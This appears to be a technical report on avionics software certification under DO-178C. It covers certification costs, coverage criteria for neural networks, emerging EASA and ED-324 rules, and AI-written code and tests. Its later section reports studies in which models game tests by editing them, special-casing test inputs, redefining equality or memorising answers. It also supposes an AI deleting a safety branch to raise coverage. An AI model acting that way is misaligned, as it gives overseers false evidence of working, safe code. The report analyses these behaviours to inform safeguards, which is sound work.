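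The ratings are also 27 years old. Several respondents said costs fell once they had supporting tools, and ordinary compilers can now measure MC/DC.

### Published prices and percentages

Synopsys, promoting its Coverity code-analysis tool, estimates that certification typically costs $25 to $100 per line of code, or $2.5 million to $10 million for 100,000 lines. It says auditors' scrutiny of the most critical code can double the cost.

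Vance Hilderman of the consultancy Afuzion states in *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014) that DO-178B raised software certification costs by 20% to 40%, and that DO-178C can raise them further. If this is the same extra cost that Synopsys gives in dollars, the software must have cost between $62 and $500 a line without it, a range too wide for planning a project.

Afuzion's *DO-178C Intro, Compliance* uses good financial or consumer software as its baseline, so a company with less disciplined habits should expect a larger percentage increase in cost.

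Afuzion's *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits* calls it a myth that software costs jump between Level B and Level A. The consultancy considers the difference minor because the extra reliability of a Level A system has to come mainly from redundant hardware. It also disputes that Level B should cost 50% to 70% more than Level C, arguing that good requirements-based tests already cover at least 80% to 90% of the branches. Afuzion sells training and advice, so it benefits if companies believe that certification is affordable with the right help. But a team can check the claim about branches on its own project.

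*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that verification can take up to seven times as much effort as other development activities, or 88% of the total. This worst-case ratio comes from a 2011 NASA call for research proposals. Moy works for AdaCore, which sells proof tools, and the other contributors include engineers from Airbus and Dassault-Aviation.

### An example budget

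The hours below are invented to show how the parts of the cost relate. The example module has 5,000 lines of code, 100 high-level requirements and 400 low-level requirements. It contains 600 Boolean expressions, and 19% of them have more than one condition, as in Chilenski's avionics sample. For these 114 expressions, MC/DC requires more than decision coverage does. The requirements-based tests are assumed to leave 57 MC/DC gaps, one in each of half these expressions, as well as 40 gaps in statement coverage and 25 in decision coverage.

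| Work | Assumption | Level C | Level B | Level A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and design | 2 hours per requirement | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Trace links | Half an hour per requirement | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| Code | 4 lines an hour | 1,250 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Reviews | 20% more at B and 40% more at A, for independence | 600 | 720 | 840 |
| Test design | 4 hours per requirement | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
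| Tests on the target computer | Same tests at each level | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Coverage analysis | 100 hours of preparation, then 6 hours per gap | 340 | 490 | 832 |
| Untraceable object code | Level A only | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Tool qualification | One coverage analyser | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Plans, quality assurance and audits | Slightly more scrutiny at higher levels | 600 | 650 | 700 |
| **Total hours** | | **6,590** | **6,910** | **7,622** |

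At $100 an hour, the module costs $659,000 at Level C, $691,000 at Level B and $762,000 at Level A. Level B costs 5% more than Level C, and Level A costs 10% more than Level B, which fits Afuzion's account.

That result depends heavily on how many gaps there are and how long each takes to resolve. Suppose instead that the programmers wrote long, tangled decisions, so that each of the 114 expressions leaves two gaps and each gap takes 20 hours. Resolving the MC/DC gaps then takes 4,560 hours instead of 342, and Level A costs 71% more than Level B. Engineers from the two projects could give honest but opposite survey answers about whether MC/DC is exorbitant.

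The budget also shows why companies care so much about the boundary between Levels D and C. Level D doesn't require testing the 400 low-level requirements or measuring coverage. Dropping just those two tasks saves 1,940 hours, nearly twice the difference between Level C and Level A.

### What raises and lowers the bill

If the team starts coverage analysis while the code is still changing, it will have to repeat the work. If it waits until the tests on the target computer are finished, a gap that reveals a missing requirement means going back to the safety engineers, the code and the test rig. A trial measurement partway through, with no attempt to close every gap, is a sensible compromise. Designing for coverage also helps. One respondent to the 1999 survey said that knowing about the MC/DC objective from the start had improved the design, and that thinking about coverage only at verification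 time brought little benefit. Programmers can also reduce the work by splitting decisions, but this weakens the tests.

In the survey, companies with many approvals attributed less cost to quality assurance than companies with few, probably because they spread the fixed costs of staff and procedures over several projects. The cost of independent verification also fell as people gained experience with DO-178B. Qualified tools could also be shared, and 83% of the respondents who had qualified tools favoured a national repository of them.

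Disagreement among officials raises the cost of compliance, and applicants can do little about it. Hayhurst and colleagues concluded that the FAA's offices created unnecessary costs by interpreting DO-178B inconsistently. Of the respondents who answered a question about successive FAA-authorised engineers, about 15% had done major rework because a new engineer disagreed with the previous one.

Changes after approval are expensive because much of the work does not depend on the size of the change. Suppose a small correction to the example module takes 15 hours of analysis, coding and new tests, and rerunning every test on the target computer takes another 400. Released alone, the correction takes 415 hours. If ten such corrections share one release and one rerun, each takes an average of 55 hours.

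### What proof saved at Airbus and Dassault

Mathematical proof has saved effort where software is verified repeatedly. At Airbus, proof replaced some unit tests on parts of the A380, A400M and A350 software. Engineers write each low-level requirement as a formal contract, which states the conditions assumed about a function's inputs and the conditions its outputs must then meet. A tool then tries to prove that the C code fulfils the contract. The engineers still have to analyse what the compiler does to the code and search by hand for code that can never run. Moy and Ledinot report that the total effort is nevertheless lower than for unit testing, particularly because proof makes maintenance easier, but they don't say by how much.

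In the example budget, testing the 400 low-level requirements takes 1,600 hours, about a fifth of the Level A total. By that estimate, using proof on a first release could save at most those hours and some of the coverage work, minus the time spent writing contracts and guiding the proof tool.

Dassault-Aviation has published how much effort it takes to check certain assertions in the flight control software of its Falcon business jets. The software relies on a few hundred of these, mostly that a value stays within some range. Control engineers used to check by hand that no abnormal input could violate them, which took about a person-month for every release. Setting up tools to prove the assertions also takes an expert about a person-month, so this saves no effort on the first release. The verification team can then rerun the proofs itself, saving roughly a person-month on each later release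 until a major change to the algorithms requires the expert again.

Dassault's figure compares proof with manual analysis, although people sometimes cite it as a saving over testing. Dassault had never tested these assertions because it had judged such tests costly and inconclusive. The case for proof as a cheaper replacement for unit tests therefore rests on Airbus's experience, for which there is no published figure here to check.

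### Delays, documents and small manufacturers

The cost of a release gives companies a reason to delay fixes. In the example above, a team that fixes a minor fault immediately pays more than seven times as much as one that holds it for the next batch. The FAA lets software fly with known faults if the team has assessed them, so waiting is often legal as well as cheaper. This is reasonable for a harmless display error, but more worrying when it delays a safety improvement. Hayhurst and colleagues warned that excessive cost could hold back equipment that would prevent accidents, though they did not measure how often this happened.

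Paperwork causes some of the delay. In the survey, 55% of respondents had updated documents at or near the end of a project in ways that made no difference to the product's safety or maintenance, and most of them said the updates delayed approval. DO-178B requires a team to send derived requirements for a system safety assessment, and it is more troubling that only 9% of respondents said they did exactly that. The most common practice, at 40%, was to link the derived requirement to a roughly related existing one, which makes the trace table look complete but skips the assessment. Yet 23% of all respondents said that a derived requirement had led to a safety-related change in the system's design. The safety assessment costs far less than MC/DC and seems to find serious problems more often.

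Fixed costs are hardest on small manufacturers. At Level C, the example module adds $132 to the cost of each aircraft if a company sells 5,000, but $13,180 if it sells 50. A company that cannot recover that much may keep an older instrument or leave the function out.

The usual reply to complaints about cost is that defects are cheaper to fix early. One survey respondent wrote that the savings from ignoring plans and standards "do not offset the long term costs". Most respondents would continue traceability and quality assurance voluntarily, which supports this argument for those two activities. Late defects are also common enough to matter, since 28% of respondents had worked on a DO-178B system whose software later needed a service bulletin or an airworthiness directive. They attributed 69 of 146 causes to requirements, 32 to design and 35 to coding. These numbers support spending more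 on requirements. They give less support to spending more on MC/DC, which comes late in a project and examines code that may correctly implement the wrong requirement.

### Attempts at lighter rules

Regulators can reduce the burden by lowering the required level, as the FAA does for the smallest aircraft. Writing a lighter standard has proved harder. In May 2020, RTCA and EUROCAE began work on a streamlined standard for drones and general aviation that would exist alongside DO-178C (RTCA, 2020). The American, European and Canadian authorities supported it, and the committee expected to finish by the third quarter of 2021. RTCA's *Terms of Reference Special Committee (SC) 240 Aviation Software Standards* (2024) no longer lists it.

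The committee had started work on a supplement on commercial off-the-shelf and open-source software. Buying a finished operating system is cheaper than writing one, but the supplier may have no low-level requirements, trace links or coverage records to provide. The buyer must then recreate that evidence or offer a substitute, such as a record of reliable service. The committee planned a separate report on where its members agreed and disagreed about service history.

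RTCA split the supplement so it could publish part of it sooner. The first version covers Levels C and D, and a revision is due to add Levels A and B in June 2027. The higher levels are harder because supporting the limit for a hazardous failure with service history alone would require about 30 million failure-free hours in comparable use, and the limit for a catastrophic failure would require a hundred times as many.

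In December 2025, while the revision was still going through comments, a committee member from the avionics maker Garmin asked whether off-the-shelf software could reach a high level of criticality. According to RTCA, the FAA and EASA representatives both replied that they needed more information and that their experts were reviewing the question. Because the FAA is still undecided about Levels A and B, a manufacturer that buys such software for a flight control computer risks paying for the evidence before it knows whether the agency will accept it.

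## Completion criteria for components built by machine learning

A neural network turns inputs into outputs through long chains of multiplication and addition. Engineers write the code for this arithmetic, but a training algorithm adjusts the numbers in it, called weights, until the outputs fit a set of examples. Structural coverage measures only how much of the code the tests execute, so a few tests can achieve full coverage while leaving most of the network's behaviour untested.

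### The reverser lock as a network

The thrust reverser's unlock rule, *(L or R) and I*, is simple enough for a single artificial neuron to compute. With true counted as 1 and false as 0, the neuron adds L, R and twice I, then adds a fixed number called the bias, which is −2 here. It outputs the total if the total is positive, and 0 otherwise. The program unlocks the reverser if the output is greater than 0.5.

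Suppose that training had settled on a bias of −3 instead.

| Test (L, R, I) | Total, bias −2 | Reverser | Total, bias −3 | Reverser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 2 | Unlocks | 1 | Unlocks |
| FFT | 0 | Stays locked | −1 | Stays locked |
| TTF | 0 | Stays locked | −1 | Stays locked |
| TFT | 1 | Unlocks | 0 | Stays locked |

With the wrong bias, the reverser unlocks only when both wheels are down, as it did when the programmer wrote "and" instead of "or". In the hand-written version, MC/DC required a test of landing on one wheel, which exposed the fault. The network's code has two decisions, whether the total is positive and whether the output exceeds 0.5, each with a single condition. Together, the tests TTT and FFT make each decision both true and false, so they achieve complete MC/DC with either bias, and the faulty network passes both.

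Such a fault can come from the training data. If the examples included no one-wheel landings, both biases would fit them perfectly and the algorithm could stop at either. An engineer could check these few numbers against HLR-1 by working through all eight cases. But a network that reads camera images may have millions of weights, and no single weight traces to a requirement.

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, measured code coverage on 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. Ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code for each network, and one input was enough for most of the networks.

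### Coverage of neurons instead of code

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* in at least one test. If *T* is the set of tests and *N* the set of neurons, then

**neuron coverage = |{n in N : out(n, x) > t for some x in T}| / |N|**

The ten inputs that covered all the code covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and 1.5% or less in three large image classifiers. A neuron counted as covered if its output, scaled to run from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.75.

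The DeepXplore tool alters inputs both to raise neuron coverage and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. A disagreement means that at least one network is wrong, so nobody has to label the correct answer first. The tool found a steering network that correctly turned left in one picture but turned right, into a guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. The tool seems to find errors mainly by searching for disagreements. In three trials, adding neuron coverage to the search made the inputs more varied but reduced the number of disagreements, from 871 to 776 in the first. Pei and colleagues consider the number of disagreements a poor measure, because tiny variations on one picture can produce many disagreements with the same cause.

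*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) adapted MC/DC to neural networks by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Its closest counterpart to MC/DC, sign-sign coverage, requires a pair of tests in which one neuron's total changes sign, the other neurons in its layer keep their signs, and a chosen neuron in the next layer changes sign.

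Sun and colleagues' worked example shows that meeting this criterion does not establish independent effect. Between two inputs, the first neuron's total goes from 0.4 to −1, the other two neurons in its layer keep their signs, and a neuron in the next layer goes from 0.8 to −14, so the pair counts as covered. But the second neuron's output also rose from 0 to 2, and its weight of −7 accounts for all of the −14. If only the first neuron had changed, the next total would have been 0, which the criterion treats as no change of sign. A true-or-false condition held fixed cannot influence the comparison, but a neuron can keep its sign and still change by any amount. Sun and colleagues recognised that checking signs alone misses much of a network's behaviour and added three criteria to complement this one.

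These measures are easy to obtain, though that does not show whether a high score is meaningful. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide a tool that reports six of the measures, and they tried it on networks including TaxiNet, which helps steer a taxiing aircraft.

### Whether covered neurons mean fewer faults

Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, started with two standard algorithms for creating adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. They added a term that raises coverage by spreading activity across more neurons. They then generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks and checked whether higher coverage was associated with three desirable properties, with 64 results for each property.

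| Property of the tests | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Make the network fail | 2 | 33 |
| Look natural | 1 | 44 |
| Produce a balanced range of outputs | 3 | 21 |

Raising neuron coverage therefore tended to make the tests worse. Gay and colleagues found something similar for ordinary avionics code, where tests generated to reach MC/DC often found fewer faults than random ones. Both results are evidence mainly against using coverage as a target. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call neuron coverage useless, but using it as a check is also a problem because the result depends on the threshold. In their six-neuron example, the same activity gives 67% coverage at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

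Neural coverage, a criterion published in 2023, avoids thresholds by measuring how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The criterion's creators had proposed ignoring any test that does not raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. It is 100 if the ±10 pair comes first and 62.5 if the ±5 pair does. On a large set of photographs, shuffling the tests changed the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a team cannot use it to decide when to stop testing.

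*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey of the field, reports a weak correlation between coverage and robustness. But Kim and colleagues point out that nearly all studies with such negative results count only adversarial examples as faults, and that nobody has assembled a comprehensive set of real faults, such as mistakes in a model's code or training settings. A coverage measure might still be good at finding real faults, but until someone shows that, a certification authority has little reason to ask for it.

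### Evidence about data and operating conditions

In a paper for a conference of aviation directors, EASA (2026) set out the evidence it expects, which does not include neuron coverage. The agency argues that a trained model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it. Most of the evidence therefore concerns the data and the conditions in which the component will operate (its operational design domain). The table compares this evidence with the nearest equivalent for ordinary code, though the match is loose.

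| Evidence | What the team must show | Nearest equivalent for ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | The limits of every condition that matters, such as visibility | High-level requirements |
| Data requirements | Correct labels, and examples from the whole domain in realistic proportions | Low-level requirements |
| Coverage of the domain | Training and test data reach every part of it | Requirements coverage analysis |
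| Performance threshold | An error rate below a stated limit | Passing the tests |
| Generalisation | Similar performance on data that played no part in training | None |
| Stability | Small changes to an input do not change the output much | Robustness tests |
| Runtime monitoring | The system detects drift, or conditions outside the domain, and responds safely | A separate safety monitor |

Data are complete if they cover every part of the domain, and representative if cases occur in them in the same proportions as in service. EASA funded research into how to check both, and its *MLEAP final deliverable* offers a grid for selecting methods. The agency does not prescribe tools or processes, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, so each applicant has to work out what will count as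 enough.

### A runway detector

In an invented example, a network finds the corners of the runway in pictures from a nose camera, and a display warns the crew if the aircraft is badly lined up. The worst failure is classified as major, so the function is Level C. The team divides the operational design domain into bands.

| Condition | Range | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the runway | 0.5 to 3.0 nautical miles | 5 |
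| Approach angle | 2.5 to 3.5 degrees | 2 |
| Sideways offset | Left, centre, right | 3 |
| Visibility | 5 km or more | 3 |
| Light | Day, low sun, dusk, night | 4 |
| Surface | Dry or wet asphalt, dry or wet concrete | 4 |

Multiplying the bands gives 1,440 combinations. The requirement is that the network misplaces a corner by more than ten pixels in no more than one image in 1,000. The team tests the network on 14,400 images, ten for each combination, from airports held out of the training data. The network fails on six images, or one in 2,400. The true failure rate is below about one in 1,200 with 95% confidence, so the network meets the requirement.

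All six failures involve low sun on wet concrete. Only 900 of the images show those conditions, so the failure rate there is one in 150, nearly seven times the limit. This problem was not visible in the overall failure rate or in the coverage figure of 100%. Ten images without a failure for one combination show only that its failure rate is below 26%. Showing a rate of one in 1,000 for every combination would take about 3,000 images without a failure for each, or 4.3 million in all.

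A representative test set would probably have missed the problem. If low sun on wet concrete accounts for 0.5% of the images in service, a representative set of 14,400 contains 72 of them, and there is a 62% chance that none of the 72 fails. The team therefore needs an evenly spread set to find weak spots and a representative set to estimate the failure rate in service.

Both calculations assume that the images are independent. If the 14,400 images came from 720 approaches, with 20 from each, glare that spoils one image will probably spoil the next. If each approach counts as one trial, even 720 approaches without an error would show only that fewer than one in 240 goes wrong. Dependence between images also affects the design of the display. At ten images a second, the requirement permits one bad image every 100 seconds, which is harmless if the display waits for several in a row before it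 reacts. That protection fails if the errors occur together, as they did in Knight and Leveson's 27 versions of one program.

The team could collect more pictures of wet concrete and retrain the network. Retraining can change every weight, so the earlier results no longer apply, and the team needs fresh test images because the old ones have influenced the design. Alternatively, the team could remove low sun on wet concrete from the domain and add a monitor that calculates the sun's position, checks the reported state of the runway and blanks the display in those conditions. The monitor is ordinary code, so DO-178C applies in the usual way. Narrowing the domain is legitimate if the safety engineers agree to it, but it can also become a way to trim the requirements until the product passes, much like writing a requirement to match code that nobody asked for.

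Six conditions are too few for a real camera, and adding five more with four bands each would bring the number of combinations to about 1.5 million. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reviews two ways to handle so many combinations. One groups similar scenarios so that fewer are needed, but it ignores interactions between conditions, such as sun and wet concrete. The other divides the domain into small sub-domains and samples each, which gives good coverage on average but not the complete coverage that EASA's wording implies. Representativeness is no easier to establish. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) describes an earlier demonstration that relied on one simple feature and a single significance test, and finds that no comprehensive process yet satisfies both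 of EASA's demands.

Even a complete process would measure coverage of only the listed conditions. Suppose that most of the training airports had a row of white lights before the runway, and the network learned to rely on them. The table has no entry for lights, so the team could fill all 1,440 combinations without finding a gap. In hand-written code, a branch that detected lights would trace to no requirement, and structural coverage analysis could expose it. Domain coverage serves the purpose of requirements coverage, but nothing in EASA's list replaces structural coverage analysis as a way to find unintended functions. Testing at new airports might reveal the dependence on lights, but only if some of those airports lack them.

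### Rules in progress

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, written in response to the EU's AI Act. EASA grades AI by the human's role, separately from the software levels. Level 1 AI assists people, Level 2 AI cooperates with them and can act under their oversight, and Level 3 AI operates with little or no human intervention. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised learning (people label the training examples) and unsupervised learning (they do not).

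The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that the agency had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. On 3 June 2026, EASA released a draft third issue of its concept paper, which is guidance rather than regulation. EASA (2026) says the draft adds Level 3 and further techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

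In industrial control, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) sorts AI components into three classes by how well existing safety standards fit them. Engineers can apply standards such as IEC 61508 in full to the first class. They cannot do so for the second, but they can identify extra methods that make up the difference. For the third, no known set of methods is enough. A technical report contains no requirements, and ISO and IEC planned TS 22440 to supply them. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) supplements ISO 26262 with guidance on safety requirements for AI, on datasets and on monitoring after release. Technical reports, technical specifications (TS) and publicly available specifications (PAS) all rank below full international standards. For ships, Bureau Veritas published *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* in 2025.

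### ED-324 and its ceiling at Level C

The closest thing to a DO-178C for trained models is a draft numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE and SAE International, an American engineering standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval* (Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues, 2022) compared several earlier standards and guidelines with the objectives then planned for the new one and found that only three covered more than half of those objectives.

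In August 2025, the committee's leaders described the draft to the FAA in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The draft's basic unit is the machine-learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing they need, assured as a single entity. The runway detector's network and the code that crops and scales its images would form one constituent. System requirements trace to the constituent as a whole, so nobody has to trace individual weights. Conventional standards still apply to the system around the constituent.

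The first issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before the component enters service, so the weights stay fixed in flight. Applicants cannot use it if the safety assessment puts the function above Level C. It also excludes information security and human factors. The committee treats a deployed model like any other software, which is either correct and qualified, possibly with open problem reports, or incorrect and not qualified. The runway detector's trouble with wet concrete could be recorded as an open problem report if the safety engineers accept a mitigation.

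The committee aimed to publish ED-324 in June 2026 but missed that date. A first SAE ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's page for *WG-114*, the European half of the committee, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

The committee presents the ceiling at Level C as a guard against the uncertainties of a new technology, but the ceiling also avoids the hardest questions about evidence. Level C requires only statement coverage, so nobody has to decide what MC/DC or decision coverage should mean for a network. The draft's performance-based approach, with its thresholds and accepted error rates, also brings back measured failure rates, which DO-178C does not use. At Level C, testing can demonstrate the required rate. The usual limit for a major failure condition is one in 100,000 hours, which takes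 about 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate at 95% confidence. A hundred simulators could run that in four months, if their images were realistic enough. The same formula requires 3 billion hours at Level A.

Raising the maximum assurance level would therefore require a kind of evidence that larger test sets alone will not provide. For hand-written code, the standards supplement testing with reviews, tracing and structural coverage, all of which depend on people being able to read the design. The committee plans a second issue on further techniques, such as reinforcement learning, but EUROCAE lists no work on Levels A and B.

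## When AI writes the certified code or its tests

Suppose a language model writes *set_lock*, the function that unlocks the thrust reverser, from requirement LLR-1. The aircraft runs ordinary code, *(L or R) and I*, with no trained weights. Engineers can read it, trace it to the requirement and measure MC/DC on it, as they would if a person had written it.

### Objectives that assume a human author

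Most of DO-178C's objectives still apply, because they concern the finished code and its tests, whoever wrote them. For example, the code must comply with the low-level requirements and follow the project's coding standard. Models do badly at following the coding standard unless someone gives them the rules. For *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, Umer (2025) had five chatbots write a checksum function in C++. According to *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026), Umer found that popular models produce no code that complies by default with MISRA C++, a set of guidelines for critical systems. Conventional checkers can find many such violations, so this is mostly an inconvenience.

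Other rules were written for human authors. A programmer whose code accepts a reverser reading only after three matching values is supposed to report that design choice as a derived requirement. A model can make the same choice without mentioning it, and then nobody will send it to the safety engineers. At Levels A and B, someone other than the author must verify the code, but the committee that finished DO-178C in 2011 had no reason to decide whether one conversation with a model can independently verify code written in another. The coming edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on the competence of the people doing the work. A model has no qualifications or work history for an assessor to examine, and its vendor may replace it between two releases of the same product.

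A language model that writes code needs no tool qualification if the team verifies everything it writes, as teams already do with unqualified compilers. Without that verification, the model could introduce an error into the aircraft, so at Level A it would need TQL-1, the strictest tool qualification. A language model seems unable to meet TQL-1, because its weights don't trace to requirements and it can give different outputs for the same request.

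The same rule applies to AI reviewers. A model whose reviews nobody checks is automating a verification step, so it needs qualification too, though usually only at the lenient TQL-5. Within that limit, one model could in principle write Level C code, write its tests and review both, because no Level C objective requires independent verification of the code.

In the example budget given earlier, writing the code takes 1,250 of the 7,622 hours at Level A. A model that wrote all of it would save at most 16% of the hours. Designing the tests takes another 2,000 hours, so a company could save more by having the model design them too.

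### What models have produced so far

Zinovyeva and colleagues, from Amazon Web Services and the car supplier AUMOVIO, built an assistant that writes C and C++ functions from requirements, interface descriptions and diagrams. They scored its output on 822 functions from production code, using pattern checkers based on AUMOVIO's rules. The best model averaged 1.22 coding violations per C function, against 2.45 for the engineers' code. The engineers did better in C++, with 0.84 against 1.25.

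The result for C is less impressive than it looks because the checkers score a function higher if it tests whether each pointer is valid, and the models add such tests everywhere. Engineers often omit them because the calling function has already checked. Zinovyeva and colleagues did not compile the generated code, run it or check it against its requirements. In a two-week trial with nine developers, one said the output always followed the rules and five said it did most of the time. The study did not record how much of the code they kept or how heavily they edited it, so it does not measure the effort saved.

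The evidence on unit tests is broader but comes from general Java code. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests that four models wrote for 895 complex functions. About one in five failed to compile or run. The rest concentrated on normal inputs. They covered 35% of the cases where a null input mattered and 24% of those where a negative number did, compared with more than 93% for true-or-false inputs. The tests scored 0.10 for exception handling on a scale from 0 to 1. In DO-178C's terms, the models are weakest at robustness tests, such as the one that feeds the reverser a lever angle of −5.0 degrees. *EmbC-Test* (2026), on embedded C, describes a remedy in which the model is given the company's requirements and existing tests. It also warns that generated tests can run without errors and still check for the wrong result.

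Models already help people with trace links. In the car project, people confirmed most of the missing links that a model proposed. *TraceDev* (2026) uses five cooperating agents to turn use cases into a program, and one of them maintains the links. It outperformed two earlier multi-agent systems on 125 use cases. Links made along with the code have less time to go out of date, but a person still has to judge whether they are right.

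No one seems to have published a trial of language models writing MC/DC test sets for certified code. There also seems to be little need for one, because researchers have generated such sets for years with search algorithms and logic solvers, as the work cited by Lee shows. Someone must still take the expected results from the requirements, and a language model could help or do harm in that step.

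### The same mistake in the code and the test

The code is one interpretation of a requirement, and a test's expected result is another. The test finds a fault when the two differ. Suppose a programmer and a tester each misread one requirement in 100. In a module with 500 requirements, the programmer misreads five. If the tester's mistakes are independent of the programmer's, the chance that the tester also misreads at least one of those five is about 5%. If one model writes both the code and the tests and repeats its misreadings, the tests miss all five faults.

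Programmers who work separately do not necessarily make independent mistakes. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program and found that they failed together more often than expected by chance. Students at two universities had written the versions without communicating with each other. The program used radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor, and each version had to pass 200 test cases before the main trial. A few kinds of fault, mostly in difficult geometric calculations, accounted for most of the shared failures.

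Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language they used, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 cases. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Agents from different vendors, writing in different languages, shared faults, many of which came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

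Ron and colleagues still consider redundancy useful, because a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed, so the rest must have averaged about 416 failures, slightly more than a single program. Voting hardly helped these trios because two of their three programs shared a fault.

Models also give the same wrong answers outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, and so do models from the same company. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%. Using another vendor's model to test the code is therefore weak protection against shared errors.

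### Keeping the tester away from the code

The evidence is stronger for hiding the code from the tester. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written, keeping the faults that were hardest to find. Tests written after the faulty code found about 14% of these faults, compared with 25% for tests written before any code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the difference. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) reports that only about 3% of the tests generated from faulty code exposed the fault, while many others confirmed the faulty behaviour as correct. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage measured on faulty code is a weak indicator of whether the tests will detect the fault.

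In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) compared several degrees of separation between the code's author and its tester. The model Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small web services and its own tests. Other testers then wrote tests in a fresh conversation, and the researchers counted how many of 46 seeded faults each set of tests found, averaged over five runs.

| Who wrote the tests | What the tester saw | Seeded faults found |
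|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification, sample tests and code | 85% |
| Same model, fresh conversation | Specification only | 91% |
| Same model, fresh conversation | Specification and code | 94% |
| Same model, fresh conversation | Specification first, then code | 95% |
| GPT-5.5, fresh conversation | Specification first, then code | 85% |

The fresh tester found more faults than the builder, although most faults were easy for both to find. The result for GPT-5.5 could reflect its ability at this task as much as the fact that it comes from a different vendor. Testers who saw only the specification raised at least one question about it in 91% of runs, and ambiguous requirements are the most likely source of shared mistakes.

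All the programs in this experiment were correct, so it could not show what happens when the builder misreads the specification. Sion and April also learned that test equipment needs checking, because their software ran some tests incorrectly and counted them as failures. The builder rejected the resulting complaints about its code, but nobody noticed the problem until after the runs.

### When passing the tests becomes the goal

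An AI told to make every test pass has easier ways to do it than fixing the code. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models take these shortcuts. They altered tests in two sets of programming tasks to contradict the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and stop if they found a faulty test, so a model could pass the altered tests only by cheating.

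When no honest solution could pass the tests, leading models of 2025 cheated often in large projects and much less in small, self-contained tasks. GPT-5 cheated in about three quarters of the large tasks when one expected value was wrong, but in only about 3% of the small ones. Some models edited the tests. Others made the program recognise a particular test, or redefined "equals" so that any answer counted as correct. These rates are weak evidence of how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists. But certified projects can also contain tests that no correct program passes, for instance when someone changes a requirement and forgets to update its test.

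Later work used tasks that models could complete honestly. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not the tests that combined them. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, but many of the programs failed hidden ones, and the gap between the two pass rates grew by about 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. Instead of a compiler, one agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too strong, because an honest but incomplete attempt would produce the same gap. Whether the agent cheated matters little to a certification team, since the visible tests pass either way.

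If *set_lock* looked up the answers to its nine tests in a table, it would do well on structural coverage too, because the tests would exercise every statement and the code might contain no decisions to which MC/DC applies. An AI told to raise coverage could delete the untested altimeter branch from *read_wheel*. Coverage would rise and every test would still pass, but the reverser would lose a protection against unlocking in flight.

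### Which existing safeguards help

Certification already has a defence against each of these hazards, though most need some adjustment when the author is a model.

| Hazard | Existing safeguard | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Code and tests share a misreading | Tests come from the requirements, and separate people verify the work | The tester should not see the code first, and a person should settle ambiguous requirements |
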